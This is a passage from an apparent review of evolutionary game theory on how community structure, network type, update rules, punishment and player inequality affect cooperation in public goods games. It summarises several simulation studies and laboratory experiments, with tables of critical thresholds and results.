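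The two conditions are equivalent but expressed in different units. In two communities of five at r = 4, a contributor gets back 0.8 of each unit contributed and loses 0.2, while the other four members of the community gain 3.2 in total, 16 times the contributor's loss.

With r = 3, selection favours cooperation in five communities of five but opposes it in two communities of five. When r is below 5, each player does better by not contributing, so the table shows that division can lead selection to favour cooperation despite a real dilemma. With two communities of five, this happens only when r is between 4 and 5. A larger r always helps cooperation here, unlike in the simulations by Kaiping and colleagues, where communities mixed far more and contained punishers.

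The requirement also depends on the game. If contributors split a fixed cost, as in the snowdrift game, it grows much more slowly with community size. If a good needs a minimum number of contributors, no reward is high enough to support cooperation in communities smaller than that minimum. Pires and Broom found that many small communities support cooperation better than a few large ones in every public goods game they studied. They cite an exception from earlier work, a model with punishment in which larger communities did better.

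### The order of birth and death

All these values depend on how one individual replaces another. Pires and Broom analysed six updating rules, and the thresholds above hold under only two of them. In one, a random individual dies and its contacts compete for the vacant place, with higher earners more likely to fill it. In the other, a random individual reproduces and its offspring replaces one of its contacts, most often a low earner.

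Under the remaining four rules, selection acts either on the first choice, as when high earners from the whole population reproduce and replace random contacts, or on randomly chosen links. Cooperation never succeeds in the strict game under these rules, whatever the reward. In the ordinary game, the same calculation gives the condition r > 1 + (Q − 1)M/(M − 1). With two communities of five, r must exceed 9. Even with a very large number of communities, r must exceed 5, where contributors already get back more than they put in, so division does not solve the dilemma.

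Under the two favourable rules, when a member of a defecting community dies, a cooperator from outside competes with the low-payoff defectors who live there to fill the vacancy. When a member of a cooperating community dies, a defector from outside competes with high-payoff cooperators. The high payoffs in cooperating communities therefore help cooperators spread to other communities and also help keep defectors out. Under the other four rules, they have only one of these effects.

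The favourable rules also weaken selection inside a community, because an individual that dies cannot compete for its own place. In a pair of one cooperator and one defector, the survivor always fills the vacant place, so the defector's higher payoff gives it no advantage. The row for communities of two therefore shows a threshold of 1, which any worthwhile public good exceeds.

Kaiping and colleagues used replacement steps that resemble the rules that act on links. Under those rules, 20 communities of ten would need r above about 10.5 to sustain cooperation without punishment, but they set r at 3. Cooperation in their model therefore probably depended on punishers, though the formula for that threshold assumes much rarer contact, weaker selection and less mutation than they used.

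### Joining two groups

*Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (Allen, Lippner and colleagues, 2016) also uses the first favourable rule, with random death and competition for the vacancy, to find the critical ratio for any network under weak selection. In its pairwise game, a cooperator loses c to give a neighbour b, and each player's payoff is the average over its neighbours. Two players with a common neighbour compete for that neighbour's place when it dies, so a cooperator has to earn more than players two steps away. The critical ratio b/c depends on how much more likely the cooperator's neighbours are to cooperate than those competitors' neighbours.

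A star, with one hub linked to many leaves, never meets this requirement. Two leaves competing for the hub's place both have the hub as their only partner, so they receive the same benefit, but a leaf that cooperates also bears the cost.

Joining two stars at their hubs changes the competition. When the hub of a defecting star dies, the other hub competes with that star's leaves. If it belongs to a cooperating star it earns nearly b − c, while the leaves earn nothing. Selection then favours cooperation when b/c exceeds 5/2, provided the stars have many leaves. With ten leaves each, the figure is 2.67. When m large stars have their hubs all linked to one another, the critical ratio is

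(3m − 1)/(2m − 2),

which is 2 for three stars, 1.75 for five, and approaches 1.5 as m grows.

Where the link attaches makes only a small difference. In the limit of many leaves, the ratio is 2.8 if the link joins two leaves and 3 if it joins a leaf to a hub. Unequal sizes hinder cooperation more. Fotouhi and colleagues found that when one large star has ten times as many leaves as the other, the ratio for joined hubs rises from 2.5 to about 4.5. They also linked the hubs in a ring and got the same formula as when every hub is linked to every other. Here too, the number of groups matters but the pattern of links between them does not.

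Joining cliques promotes cooperation much less. In a clique of N players everyone competes with everyone else, so a gift always helps a rival. The formula gives a negative critical ratio, −(N − 1), so selection can favour harming others at a cost to oneself but never helping them at a cost. If a single link joins two cliques of n players, the ratio becomes positive but is close to n². For two cliques of ten, a gift's benefit must exceed 99.9 times its cost.

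Two cliques of ten joined by one link therefore do better than the same cliques unconnected and better than one clique of 20, since selection never favours cooperation in either of those. The advantage is mostly theoretical, and Fotouhi and colleagues say that such a ratio might be infeasible in practice. They found ways to lower it by placing go-betweens on the link:

| Structure | Critical b/c |
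|---|---|
| One clique of any size | None |
| Two cliques of 100, joined by one link | About 10,000 |
| The same, with one go-between on the link | About 4,030 |
| The same, with two go-betweens | About 360 |
| Five cliques of 100, all linked to one go-between | Roughly 160 |

When two cliques are joined by a direct link or one go-between, the benefit-to-cost ratio needed for cooperation grows with the square of the clique size. With two go-betweens, or with three or more cliques sharing one go-between, it grows in proportion to clique size. A buyer–seller network in which every buyer deals with every seller never supports cooperation alone. If two such networks, each with n buyers and n sellers, are joined by one link, the required ratio is about 2n.

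### Two islands of unequal size

Allen and colleagues also considered islands, where people have strong ties to everyone on their own island and very weak ties to everyone elsewhere. For equal islands, their critical ratio has the same formula as the strict rule of Pires and Broom, so the ratio for two islands of ten is 81. This is expected because, as Hauert showed, a public goods game in a well-mixed group is equivalent to a set of pairwise games.

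Pires and Broom assumed that all communities are the same size. The two-island formula of Allen and colleagues does not, and it shows how much depends on that assumption. For 20 players with very rare contact between the islands, it gives:

| Sizes of the two islands | Critical b/c |
|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 81 |
| 11 and 9 | 102 |
| 12 and 8 | 422 |
| 13 and 7 | None |

Cooperation is possible on two islands only if the square of the difference between their sizes is less than the total population. Islands of 107 and 93 can support it at some very high benefit-to-cost ratio, but islands of 108 and 92 cannot. For three or more islands, Allen and colleagues found that equal sizes are again best in the cases they could solve. If nothing else supports cooperation, splitting a population into two fully connected communities of unequal size is therefore among the least promising ways to divide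 it.

These thresholds are exact only for weak selection. In simulations on networks of 100 players, Allen and colleagues found them accurate when cooperating lowered reproductive success by up to 2.5%, about the reduction other researchers had measured for a cooperative behaviour in yeast.

### Communities in real networks

Fotouhi and colleagues tested irregular networks because real communities are neither cliques nor stars. They generated ten random 40-player networks that were all poor at supporting cooperation, then joined them in pairs, trying every possible single link between the two. For most pairs, the typical joined network had a much better critical ratio than its parts. The improvement was smallest for networks in which selection strongly favoured harming others.

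They then used an algorithm to divide real friendship networks, from two school classes, a karate club and a high school, into communities. Each whole network supported cooperation better than its separate communities did. But separating the communities removed links they depended on, so this result shows the value of those links and is not evidence that splitting a mixed population improves cooperation.

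The pattern of links can matter again when communities have more contact and players always copy the best earner. Lozano, Arenas and Sánchez, in *Mesoscopic structure conditions the emergence of cooperation on social networks*, simulated a game between pairs on two real networks. One links people at a Spanish university who emailed each other, and the other links users of an encryption program who vouched for one another. Two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector who meets a cooperator earns a temptation payoff between 1 and 2, and all other payoffs are zero. Each player copies the neighbour who earned the most in the last round, unless the player earned more.

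As the temptation payoff rose from 1 to nearly 2, the share of cooperators on the email network fell from almost 100% to about 15%, while on the encryption network it changed by no more than about ten percentage points. The email network's communities have many links to one another, and their members have similar numbers of contacts. The encryption network's communities have few links between them, and many have a local hub connected to most members. Lozano and colleagues argue that such a hub stabilises its community, since most members copy it and a strategy that enters through a less connected member rarely spreads.

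To test this, they built artificial networks of 10,000 players in 75 communities, varying only how many links ran between communities and whether the communities had hubs. The two versions modelled on the real networks reproduced the contrast between the real ones, although they differed from them in most other statistical properties.

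## Simulations and theory on networks and lattices

A network of email contacts shows which pairs of people interact. This is enough to model a game between pairs, but a public goods game is played in groups, which a list of pairs does not identify. Modellers usually define the groups by having every player host one game with all of its neighbours. A player with six neighbours then plays in seven groups, its own and one hosted by each neighbour. This method can create groups that never existed, and it also determines how much groups overlap and whom players copy.

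### Real groups and invented ones

A player–group network links each player to the groups they actually belong to, so modellers don't have to guess group membership. In each round, every group plays its own public goods game, and a player's payoff is the total over all their groups. Each player cooperates either in all of their groups or in none. Depending on the model, a cooperator contributes either one unit to every group or one unit split among all their groups, as a scientist splits limited time among several papers.

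Suppose a scientist has written three papers, each with two different colleagues. On the player–group network, she plays in three groups of three. On the plain network, she has six neighbours, so she hosts a group of seven people who never all worked together. Each colleague also hosts a group of three, so each trio of coauthors plays twice. At r = 2, a contributor gets back 0.67 of each unit in a group of three but only 0.29 in the group of seven.

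Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues measured the effect of this distortion in *Evolutionary Games defined at the Network Mesoscale*, using data on 13,861 physicists and their 19,465 papers. Papers averaged 2.76 authors, but physicists averaged 6.44 co-authors, so grouping each physicist with all their co-authors produced groups averaging more than seven members. Players could copy only their co-authors in both versions, so only the groups differed. With the real groups of co-authors on each paper, cooperation appeared at a lower r and rose faster as r increased. This held under both payment schemes and all three copying rules they tested.

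Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues acknowledge that much of the gain probably comes from the smaller size of the real groups. They argue that a plain network makes cooperation look harder than it is. With the real groups and a payment in every game, values of r between 1 and 2 were enough for cooperation.

When cooperators divided a single unit among all their papers, cooperation sometimes took hold at an r below 1. Prolific authors contribute little to each paper and receive returns from many, so their co-authors copy them. But a pool with r below 1 returns less than the contributors put in, so a population that cooperates fully has a lower total payoff than one that defects. This is an extreme case of the gap between cooperation and welfare that Han and colleagues describe.

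Differences in how many links players have turned out to affect cooperation less than earlier work had suggested. Simulations had shown far more cooperation on scale-free networks, in which a few players have very many links, than on networks where everyone has a similar number. But when each player hosts a group with its neighbors, a scale-free network also has very unequal group sizes. *Disentangling Social and Group heterogeneities*, by Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues, separated the two effects. They built networks of 5,000 players in which every group had the same size (three, four or five) and varied only how unevenly group memberships were distributed among players.

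With a payment in every game, cooperation began at an r of about half the group size on both kinds of network. As r increased further, cooperation jumped to 100% where players belonged to similar numbers of groups, but rose slowly where a few players belonged to very many. Scale-free networks no longer had an advantage.

With one unit per player, cooperation started at a lower r on the uneven networks than on the even ones, when r was about a fifth of the group size. In groups of three, this is an r of 0.6, at which contributing makes the population poorer. In groups of four or five, players on the even networks cooperated more when r was large.

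These comparisons also depended on the copying rule. When players chose whom to copy in proportion to earnings and paid in every game, the two kinds of network behaved alike. When players always copied their best-earning neighbour, the even networks reached full cooperation sooner under both payment schemes.

### Overlap and imitation

Peña and Rochat (2012), in *Bipartite Graphs as Models of Population Structures in Evolutionary Multiplayer Games*, examined two further choices that the hosting recipe makes without comment. One is how much the groups overlap. They compared four arrangements in which every player belongs to the same number of groups and all groups have the same size. On a square lattice where players host their four nearest neighbours, each player belongs to five groups of five and so has 20 meetings per round. The arrangements differ in how many different people those meetings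 involve:

| Arrangement | Different co-players |
|---|---|
| Ring, each player linked to the two nearest on either side | 8 |
| Square lattice | 12 |
| Random network, four links each | about 16 |
| Groups drawn at random | about 20 |

Arrangements with more overlap generally produced at least as much cooperation as those with less at every r tested. When the same people meet repeatedly, cooperators find one another more easily and have fewer contacts with the defectors around them.

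The other choice is whom players copy. Under the hosting recipe, players play with their neighbours' neighbours but copy only their neighbours. Peña and Rochat let players copy anyone they played with. This raised cooperation slightly on a ring but lowered it on scale-free networks, enough to cancel any advantage those networks had.

A star network in which only the hub cooperates shows why. Suppose each cooperator has one unit to spread over its games. With very many leaves, the hub contributes 1 and collects about r/2 from the games that the leaves host. A defecting leaf earns almost nothing, so leaves that can copy only the hub start to cooperate once r exceeds 2. If leaves can also copy one another, they compare cooperating leaves with defecting ones. A cooperating leaf gets back r/4 from the half unit it puts into its own game with the hub and almost nothing from the other half, so it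 earns less than a defecting leaf until r exceeds 4. When r is between 2 and 4, copying among the leaves therefore counteracts copying of the hub, and Peña and Rochat found that full cooperation could take arbitrarily long to arrive.

Making only the players' memberships unequal raised cooperation at every r. Making only the group sizes unequal raised it up to a certain r and lowered it beyond that, as cooperators gathered in small groups and defectors in large ones.

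The benefit of unequal memberships seems to conflict with *Disentangling Social and Group heterogeneities*, where they often hindered cooperation. The set-up may explain the difference. In Peña and Rochat's baseline, every player belonged to exactly the same number of groups. Their players were also more likely to copy people with whom they shared several groups, especially small ones, which gives well-connected players more influence.

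### What players know about one another's earnings

All these models assume that players see others' total earnings, including those from groups they do not share. Gracia-Lázaro, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2014) varied this assumption in *Inter-groups information exchange drives Cooperation in the Public Goods Game*. Their networks had 1,000 players and 1,000 groups of ten, with each player in between 2 and 32 groups. At each step a player picked one of its groups, then a random member of that group, and compared earnings. Earnings from other groups had a weight between 0 and 1.

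At full weight, cooperation took hold when r exceeded about 9 for players who contributed in every game, and about 7 for players who spread one unit over all their games. At weight zero, cooperation did not take hold at any value of r. A defector always earns more than a cooperator in the same group, so players who see only that group copy defectors more often than cooperators.

Only a little outside information was needed, since the critical r changed slowly over most of the range of weights and rose sharply only near zero. But information did not remove much of the dilemma. At r = 9 in a group of ten, a player loses only a tenth of each unit contributed, so the network had only a small loss to overcome.

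Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues also let group sizes vary while every player belonged to ten groups. Unless outside information was scarce, cooperation then needed a higher r than in the networks with well-connected players. It probably came from small groups that happened to contain only cooperators. Their members earned enough to resist defectors, and players in larger groups had reason to copy them if they knew of those earnings. Cooperative communities spread their strategy in a similar way, through occasional contact with outsiders.

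### Why a star supports public goods

Some networks divide the players into two sets, with links only between the sets. The simplest is the star, with the hub in one set and the leaves in the other. In the pairwise game of Allen and colleagues, selection never favours cooperation on a star. *Public goods games on any population structure* (Wang and Su, 2024) found that selection does favour cooperation on a star in a public goods game once r exceeds 4.

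The theory covers any network under weak selection and uses the hosting recipe, with each player's payoff averaged over its games. The result for the star network is easiest to follow when a random player dies and its neighbours compete for the vacancy. When a leaf dies, the hub always fills the vacancy, because the leaf has no other neighbour. Payoffs therefore matter only when the hub dies and the leaves compete to replace it.

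Each leaf plays two games, one that it hosts with only the hub and one that the hub hosts with all the leaves. All leaves receive the same amount from the hub's game, and the hub's contribution to a leaf's own game is worth the same to every leaf, so these amounts cancel when leaves compete. A cooperating leaf contributes 1 to each game and gets back r/2 from the game it hosts. Its advantage over a defecting leaf is therefore r/2 − 2, which is positive when r is above 4, regardless of the number of leaves.

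In the pairwise game a leaf's gift goes entirely to the hub, so a cooperating leaf always trails a defecting one.

Wang and Su call the share that a contributor recovers "self-reciprocity" and stress that it is not enough on its own. On a fully connected network everybody shares every pool, so defectors stay ahead however large r becomes. Self-reciprocity works only where the network divides the games so that some rivals do not share in a given pool, as in a leaf's private game with the hub.

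The threshold of 4 is less impressive than it looks. A leaf that contributes 2 in total gets back r/2 from its own game and a little from the hub's, so once r exceeds 4, contributing raises its payoff even if nobody else contributes. The same is true of the hub once r exceeds about 2. When selection favours cooperation on the star, players therefore have no reason to defect except that others are defecting and earning more.

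A lattice has a higher threshold but does better by this standard, because it supports cooperation at a real personal cost. With eight neighbours each, players form groups of nine, and Wang and Su give a threshold of about 5.79 under the same updating rule. At that threshold, a contributor recovers only 0.64 of each unit contributed. Joining two large stars at their hubs also supports cooperation at a personal cost, with a threshold of 2.67 or 1.82 depending on the updating rule.

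The same caution applies to Wang and Su's comparison across all 12,111 connected networks of three to eight players. They report thresholds of 30 or less on about 99% of them, and only the fully connected networks never supported cooperation. Networks in which every buyer deals with every seller therefore support cooperation in the public goods game at some r, though they never do in the pairwise game. In the pairwise game, cooperation was impossible on every network under two of their updating rules and on just over half under the third.

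No group in these networks has more than eight members, so when r is above 8, contributors in every group get back more than they put in. A threshold of 30 therefore does not show that a network overcomes a dilemma. In a pairwise game, a gift always leaves the giver worse off, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. Pires and Broom's strict public goods game, in which contributors recover nothing from their own contributions, would make a fairer comparison.

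Wang and Su also calculated thresholds for four real networks. One links 16 tribes in the New Guinea highlands by their friendly and hostile relations. Each tribe has 7.25 links on average, and cooperation requires an r of about 13 to 17, depending on the updating rule and on whether payoffs are added or averaged. The average group has about eight members, so here too, at that r, tribes in most groups would already gain from their own contributions. Networks of Australian schoolchildren and of barn swallows had thresholds between roughly 1.4 and 2.2 times the average number of neighbours. Wang and Su conclude that networks alone cannot fully explain cooperation in such populations.

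### How punishers escape on a lattice

Punishment could support cooperation where the network alone does not. Most simulations of punishment in space use a square lattice in which each player belongs to five groups of five and copies one of its four nearest neighbours. *Punish, but not too hard* reports that, without punishment, cooperators survive on this lattice only if r is above 3.74 and eliminate defectors only if r is above 5.49. The fines and costs below are per defector in a group, as in the earlier sections. The original papers give totals for four co-players, which are four times as large.

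Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues (2010), in *Evolutionary establishment of moral and double moral standards through spatial interactions*, started with equal numbers of plain contributors, defectors, contributors who punish and defectors who punish other defectors. One of their runs, on a lattice of 10,000 players with r = 4.4 and a fine and cost of 0.025 each, shows how punishers get away from second-order free riders:

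| Iterations | State of the lattice |
|---|---|
| 10 | Defectors prevail |
| 100 | Plain contributors prevail, and punishing defectors have nearly gone |
| 500 | Punishers and plain contributors occupy separate patches, with defectors between them |
| 2,000 | Plain contributors have gone, and a large majority of punishers lives with a few defectors |

The patches are key because once defectors separate the two kinds, punishers and plain contributors no longer compete directly. Each group has to defend its own borders against defectors, and punishers do this better. Defectors take ground from plain contributors, and punishers then take it from the defectors.

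Structure and punishment both contribute to this result. Cooperators would survive at r = 4.4 without any fines. But in a well-mixed population, a fine of 0.025 could not make full cooperation stable at this r, because that requires a fine of at least 0.03.

*Punish, but not too hard* also includes a lattice run at a lower r of 3.8, with a cost of 0.025. The players started in equal thirds as plain contributors, punishers and defectors, and the defectors disappeared once the fine passed about 0.08. In a well-mixed population with the same parameters, about 80% of players would have to start as punishers for cooperation to win, even if there were no plain contributors to undercut them.

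If fines are high relative to their cost, defectors die out early, and punishers and plain contributors then earn the same. Their patches still shift at random, and punishers eventually take over because they are already the majority, but this can take up to ten million iterations. Rare mutations speed up the takeover by producing new defectors, who hurt plain contributors more than punishers. In the well-mixed model of Hauert and colleagues, new defectors produced by mutation instead gradually reduced the number of punishers.

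Helbing and colleagues found that punishers also displaced plain contributors in groups of up to 25, and got similar results on random networks with four links per player. They expect the effect to disappear when everybody interacts with everybody.

Punishers who defect themselves are less useful. *Punish, but not too hard* also tested a population of plain contributors, defectors and defectors who fine other defectors. At r = 3.8, these punishing defectors affected the outcome only if the cost of punishing was below about 0.024. Cooperation was highest at an intermediate fine. The punishing defectors also fined one another, so very heavy fines eliminated them and the outcome was the same as without punishment.

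Defectors may also fine cooperators, which researchers call antisocial punishment. Szolnoki and Perc (2017), in *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment*, gave defectors and cooperators equally strong fines. At r = 3.8 this made almost no difference. At r = 3, a lattice with only punishing cooperators and punishing defectors always ended in defection, whatever the fine and cost, but adding plain defectors could let cooperation win. With a fine of 0.2 and a cost of 0.09, the cooperators nearly died out, but one small patch of punishing cooperators survived among plain defectors. A thin layer of plain defectors kept the punishing defectors away from the patch, and the punishing cooperators eventually took over the lattice. This outcome needs a large population, because on a small lattice the patch could easily have died out by chance.

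Cui, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Cooperator-driven and defector-driven punishments*, also found networks more favourable to punishers than well-mixed populations. In their model, punishers pay an organisation to do the fining, and punishers and plain contributors help each other instead of competing for territory. But *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations* reports that network structure can hinder the evolution of punishment. Its punishers also fine contributors who do not punish (second-order free riders), which may be why they have less to gain from living in separate patches.

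### Punishing a neighbour's neighbour

In *Indirect punishment can outperform direct punishment in promoting cooperation in structured populations* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2025), punishers choose their targets by distance, whereas cross-subset punishers choose them by label. Players on a square lattice play a prisoner's dilemma with each of their eight nearest neighbours. Punishers then fine either the defectors among those eight (direct punishment) or the defectors among the 16 players one step further out (indirect punishment). An indirect punisher never plays with the players it fines, but they may be exploiting its neighbours.

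Two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn nothing. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator loses d and the defector earns 1 + d, so a larger d makes the dilemma harsher. Without punishment, the lattice can sustain cooperation at d = 0.05 but not at d = 0.2. At both values, indirect punishment did better than direct punishment only when the cost and the fine were both low and the fine was slightly higher than the cost.

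With d = 0.2 and a fine of 0.2, indirect punishment produced more cooperation if punishing cost less than 0.04, and full cooperation if it cost less than 0.02. Cooperation disappeared at a cost of 0.10 under indirect punishment but lasted until the cost reached 0.15 under direct punishment.

At a cost of 0.03, indirect punishment established cooperation at a fine of 0.10, slightly lower than direct punishment required. As the fine rose further, plain contributors replaced the indirect punishers and cooperation collapsed. It returned only when the fine passed 0.58, and eliminating defectors took a fine of 0.66, compared with 0.26 under direct punishment. Indirect punishers seem more exposed to second-order free riders, so the protection that punishers get from separation on a lattice depends on whom they fine.

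Wen and colleagues explain the advantage at low cost by considering a patch of defectors surrounded by punishers. Defectors at the edge of the patch have more punishers two steps away than one step away, so they lose more to fines, while the punishers bear little extra cost. The reverse holds when punishers are surrounded by defectors, which is why punishers do badly when the cost is high.

Indirect and direct punishment differ partly in the amount of punishment, as in Feng and colleagues' comparison of divided and uniform populations. An indirect punisher has up to 16 targets and a direct one up to eight, so the same fine and cost allow twice as much punishment. Doubling both for direct punishers would equalise the maximum. Indirect punishment gives full cooperation at a fine of 0.2 and a cost of 0.01, so the matching direct punishment would have a fine of 0.4 and a cost of 0.02. Direct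 punishment had already eliminated defectors with a lighter fine and a higher cost, so it should do so at these values too.

### Cross-subset punishment on a network

No one appears to have modeled cross-subset punishment on a lattice or a bipartite graph. In Feng and colleagues' model, groups still form at random from the whole population. The results above allow some predictions, which depend on where the two labels are placed on the network.

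On a lattice where each player hosts a game with its four nearest neighbours, a lone defector meets 20 potential punishers across its five groups, counting repeats. If every cooperator punishes, all 20 fine it. If cooperators fine only defectors with the other label and the labels are scattered at random, about ten do. If the labels alternate like the squares of a chessboard, only eight do, because only the four nearest neighbours carry the other label and each meets the defector twice. If A occupies one half of the lattice and B the other, a defector far from the boundary pays no fines. Cooperation there would depend on the lattice structure alone, and so would require r above 3.74.

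The chessboard would also require a change to Feng and colleagues' model, because players copy only members of their own subset and none of a player's nearest neighbours on a chessboard belongs to it. A modeller would have to let players copy the other subset or copy from further away, and earlier results suggest that this choice could change the outcome.

On the chessboard, cross-subset punishers would mostly fine their nearest neighbours, as direct punishers do, while own-subset punishers would fine only players two steps away. Wen and colleagues found that direct punishment worked over a wider range of costs and fines, which hints that cross-subset punishment might be the safer of the two, although they studied a different game with larger neighbourhoods.

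On a star, Wang and Su's argument extends to a full calculation if every cooperator punishes and the hub can copy the leaves. Suppose the hub is subset A and the leaves are subset B. Under cross-subset punishment, the leaves never fine one another. A leaf and the hub share two games, so a defecting leaf pays 2γ when the hub cooperates, and a cooperating leaf pays 2λ when the hub defects. Under weak selection, a single cooperator then has a better chance of taking over than a single defector would have if

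r > 4 − 2(γ − λ).

If the n leaves also fine one another in the hub's game, the condition becomes

r > 4 − (n + 2)(γ − λ).

With ten leaves, the thresholds are:

| Fine (γ) | Cost (λ) | Everyone punishes | Punishment only across subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 6.4 | 4.4 |

Cross-subset punishment gives the lower threshold only when fines are smaller than the cost of imposing them, and in that case the star graph would do better with no punishment. The finite well-mixed population showed the same pattern.

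## Laboratory experiments with unequal players and restricted punishment

Most of the models so far assume that cooperators fine every defector the rules allow them to, that the fine is fixed, and that players copy those who earn more. People in a laboratory choose how much to contribute, whom to fine and how heavily, so experiments can test some of these assumptions, although a session usually lasts only an hour or two.

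### Rich and poor players

In *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026) had 1,692 students in Beijing play 16 versions of the game, all without punishment. Ten versions used pairs, who played together for at least 20 rounds. In each round the two players held 48 tokens between them, either 24 each or 36 and 12, and each decided how many to contribute. The experimenters multiplied each contribution by the contributor's productivity, which could also differ between the two. Inequality was "aligned" if the richer player was more productive and "misaligned" if the poorer player was.

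In the linear game, the two players split the multiplied total equally. In the threshold game, each received 20 tokens if the multiplied total reached a target, and nothing if it fell short. The target was half of what the pair could produce by contributing everything. Wang and colleagues measured success by the surplus, which is the amount by which a pair's earnings exceeded its 48 tokens, as a share of those 48. The largest possible surplus follows from the rules:

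| Pair | Largest surplus, linear game | Largest surplus, threshold game |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 60% | 33% |
| Unequal endowments only | 60% | 33% |
| Unequal productivity only | 60% | 50% |
| Aligned inequality | 75% | 42% |
| Misaligned inequality | 45% | 58% |

In the linear game, aligned pairs earned the highest surplus and misaligned pairs the lowest. Equal and aligned pairs both contributed about 70% of their tokens, but the aligned pairs' contributions were worth more because most came from the more productive player. Misaligned pairs contributed about 55%. If both members of a pair gave the same share of their tokens, these rates would produce a surplus of about 52% for aligned pairs, 42% for equal pairs and 25% for misaligned pairs.

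Misaligned pairs also had less reason to contribute. If both players give everything, each receives 42 tokens in an aligned pair but only 34.8 in a misaligned one. The rich player starts with 36, so this outcome leaves them better off only in an aligned pair. Both players contributed everything in 43.5% of rounds in aligned pairs, but only in 18.3% of rounds in misaligned ones.

In the threshold game, pairs with unequal endowments earned the lowest surpluses whether or not the inequality was aligned, even though misaligned pairs had the most to gain. Wang and colleagues attribute this to disagreement about fairness. A rich player may think that both should give the same number of tokens, while a poor player may think that both should give the same proportion. A pair that falls even slightly short of the target loses everything it contributed, and many unequal pairs missed or overshot the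 target in the early rounds.

Groups of four, with two players of each type, produced the same ranking of surpluses. But in the threshold game, the unequal groups kept failing through all the rounds instead of improving with practice.

An earlier threshold experiment, *Cooperation and coordination in heterogeneous populations* (Wang and colleagues, 2023), had 558 students play in pairs with equal or unequal endowments or productivity, then play again in the opposite role with a new partner. Participants favoured the outcome in which both players give the same proportion of their endowment. The 2026 paper takes the data for three of its threshold versions from this experiment, so the agreement between the two papers is weaker support than two independent experiments would give.

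Making rewards unequal can lower cooperation even when nobody's reward falls. In *The Effects of Social Distance and Asymmetric Reward and Punishment* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2022), 80 students played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs. They cooperated 86% of the time when mutual cooperation earned each player 3 points, but 66% of the time when it earned one player 6 and the other 3. In the unequal condition, the favoured players' cooperation rate did not differ significantly from that of the others.

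These results are less favorable to inequality than those of the lattice models, in which moderate inequality often helped cooperation. One reason may be that the players in those models have no memory. In the linear game of Wang and colleagues, players gave more after their partner had given more. A simulation in which players cared about fairness but did not respond to their partner's last move could not reproduce the high contributions.

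### Who counts as a free rider?

In models where players can only cooperate or defect, it is clear who defected. When players differ, people have to decide how much each player should give before they can punish anyone for giving too little.

Reuben and Riedl (2013), in *Enforcement of contribution norms in public good games with heterogeneous populations*, studied unequal players in groups of three. In the equal groups, each member had 20 points, and each point contributed returned half a point to every member, so contributors lost half of what they gave. In other groups, one member instead had 40 points, or had 20 but received 0.75 from each contributed point.

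In a preliminary survey, 225 students who were not playing largely agreed on what a fair contribution would be in equal groups, but disagreed considerably about unequal ones.

Without punishment, players in every kind of group moved towards giving nothing, and inequality made little difference. Players kept up their contributions much better in the linear game of Wang and colleagues, perhaps because they lost less by giving. An equal player in a pair lost only 0.2 of each token given.

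With punishment, some groups of every kind reached full contributions. The others settled on different rules:

| Difference between members | Contributions in groups that did not reach the maximum |
|---|---|
| One has twice the points and may give them all | In proportion to points held |
| One has twice the points but may give no more than the others | About equal |
| One gains more from the public good | About equal |

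Reuben and Riedl traced these patterns to fines on players who broke the group's rule. When endowments differed, members largely agreed on the rule, even when it favoured some of them, but when benefits differed, they tended to punish in ways that suited themselves. A split in the population can therefore change what people punish as well as who punishes whom. Feng and colleagues' model includes only the change in who punishes.

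### Two against two

*Network Architecture and Mutual Monitoring in Public Goods Experiments* (Carpenter, Kariv and Schotter, 2010) reports a laboratory experiment on networks that includes cross-subset punishment almost exactly as Feng and colleagues define it. In the experiment, 264 students in New York and Berkeley played 15 rounds in groups of four. Each player received 25 tokens per round, and every contributed token returned 0.4 tokens to each member, so r = 1.6. Each member earned 40 tokens if the group contributed everything and 25 if it contributed nothing.

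Players then saw what certain other members had contributed and could fine them, paying half a token for each token they took away. The computer formed new groups every round, but each player kept the same position (A, B, C or D) throughout. A network linking the positions determined who could see and fine whom.

In one network, A and C could fine B and D, and B and D could fine A and C. Nobody could fine the other member of their own pair, so the pairs {A, C} and {B, D} are two equal subsets with cross-subset punishment. In the complete network, everyone could fine everyone, as in a uniform population. Four other networks also fit the cross-subset pattern, with fewer links or subsets of unequal size:

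| Who can fine whom | Share of tokens contributed | Chance that a player who gave nothing was fined | Average earnings | Lost to punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone fines everyone | 56% | 48% | 31.6 | 1.8 |
| Two against two, each fines both opponents | 55% | 42% | 28.6 | 4.6 |
| Two against two, each fines one opponent | 60% | 69% | 30.0 | 4.0 |
| Two against two in a chain: A fines B, B fines C, C fines D | 25% | 25% | 27.6 | 1.2 |
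| One against three, in both directions | 51% | 47% | 30.7 | 2.0 |
| One fines three, who cannot fine back | 33% | 37% | 28.3 | 1.6 |

The last column is the difference between what players would have earned from their contributions alone and what they took home.

Players contributed least in the two networks that left one player safe from fines. When each player could fine both opponents, dividing the group in two barely changed contributions but more than doubled the losses to punishment. The divided groups earned about 3 tokens less per player than the undivided ones, whereas in Feng and colleagues' model a divided population loses less to punishment and so has higher welfare.

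The model holds the fine constant, but the students chose how much to fine. Players in the two-against-two network fined slightly less often than those in the complete network, but more heavily when they did. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that when three people can fine the same defector, each holds back because the others may also act and they cannot discuss how to share the job, while each does more when there are fewer possible punishers. The heavier fines may also explain why contributions did not fall, although the equations predict a fall when there are fewer punishers and the fine is unchanged.

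The one-against-three network gives some support to the balance condition, which requires members of the smaller subset to impose the larger fine. The player who faced three opponents punished more than players in the complete network, who also had three targets, and earned less as a result. The three opponents each took away only 0.78 tokens on average, and the players had not been told to divide the punishment this way.

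Punishing also lowers cooperators' payoffs in the model, so it predicts that people contribute less when they have more defectors to fine. Carpenter and colleagues found that each additional person who could fine a player raised that player's contribution by about 3.5 tokens, but the number of people the player could fine made no difference. Contributors in the laboratory could decline to punish, and many did. Even in the complete network, more than half of those who gave nothing received no fine.

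### Twenty people and fifteen rounds

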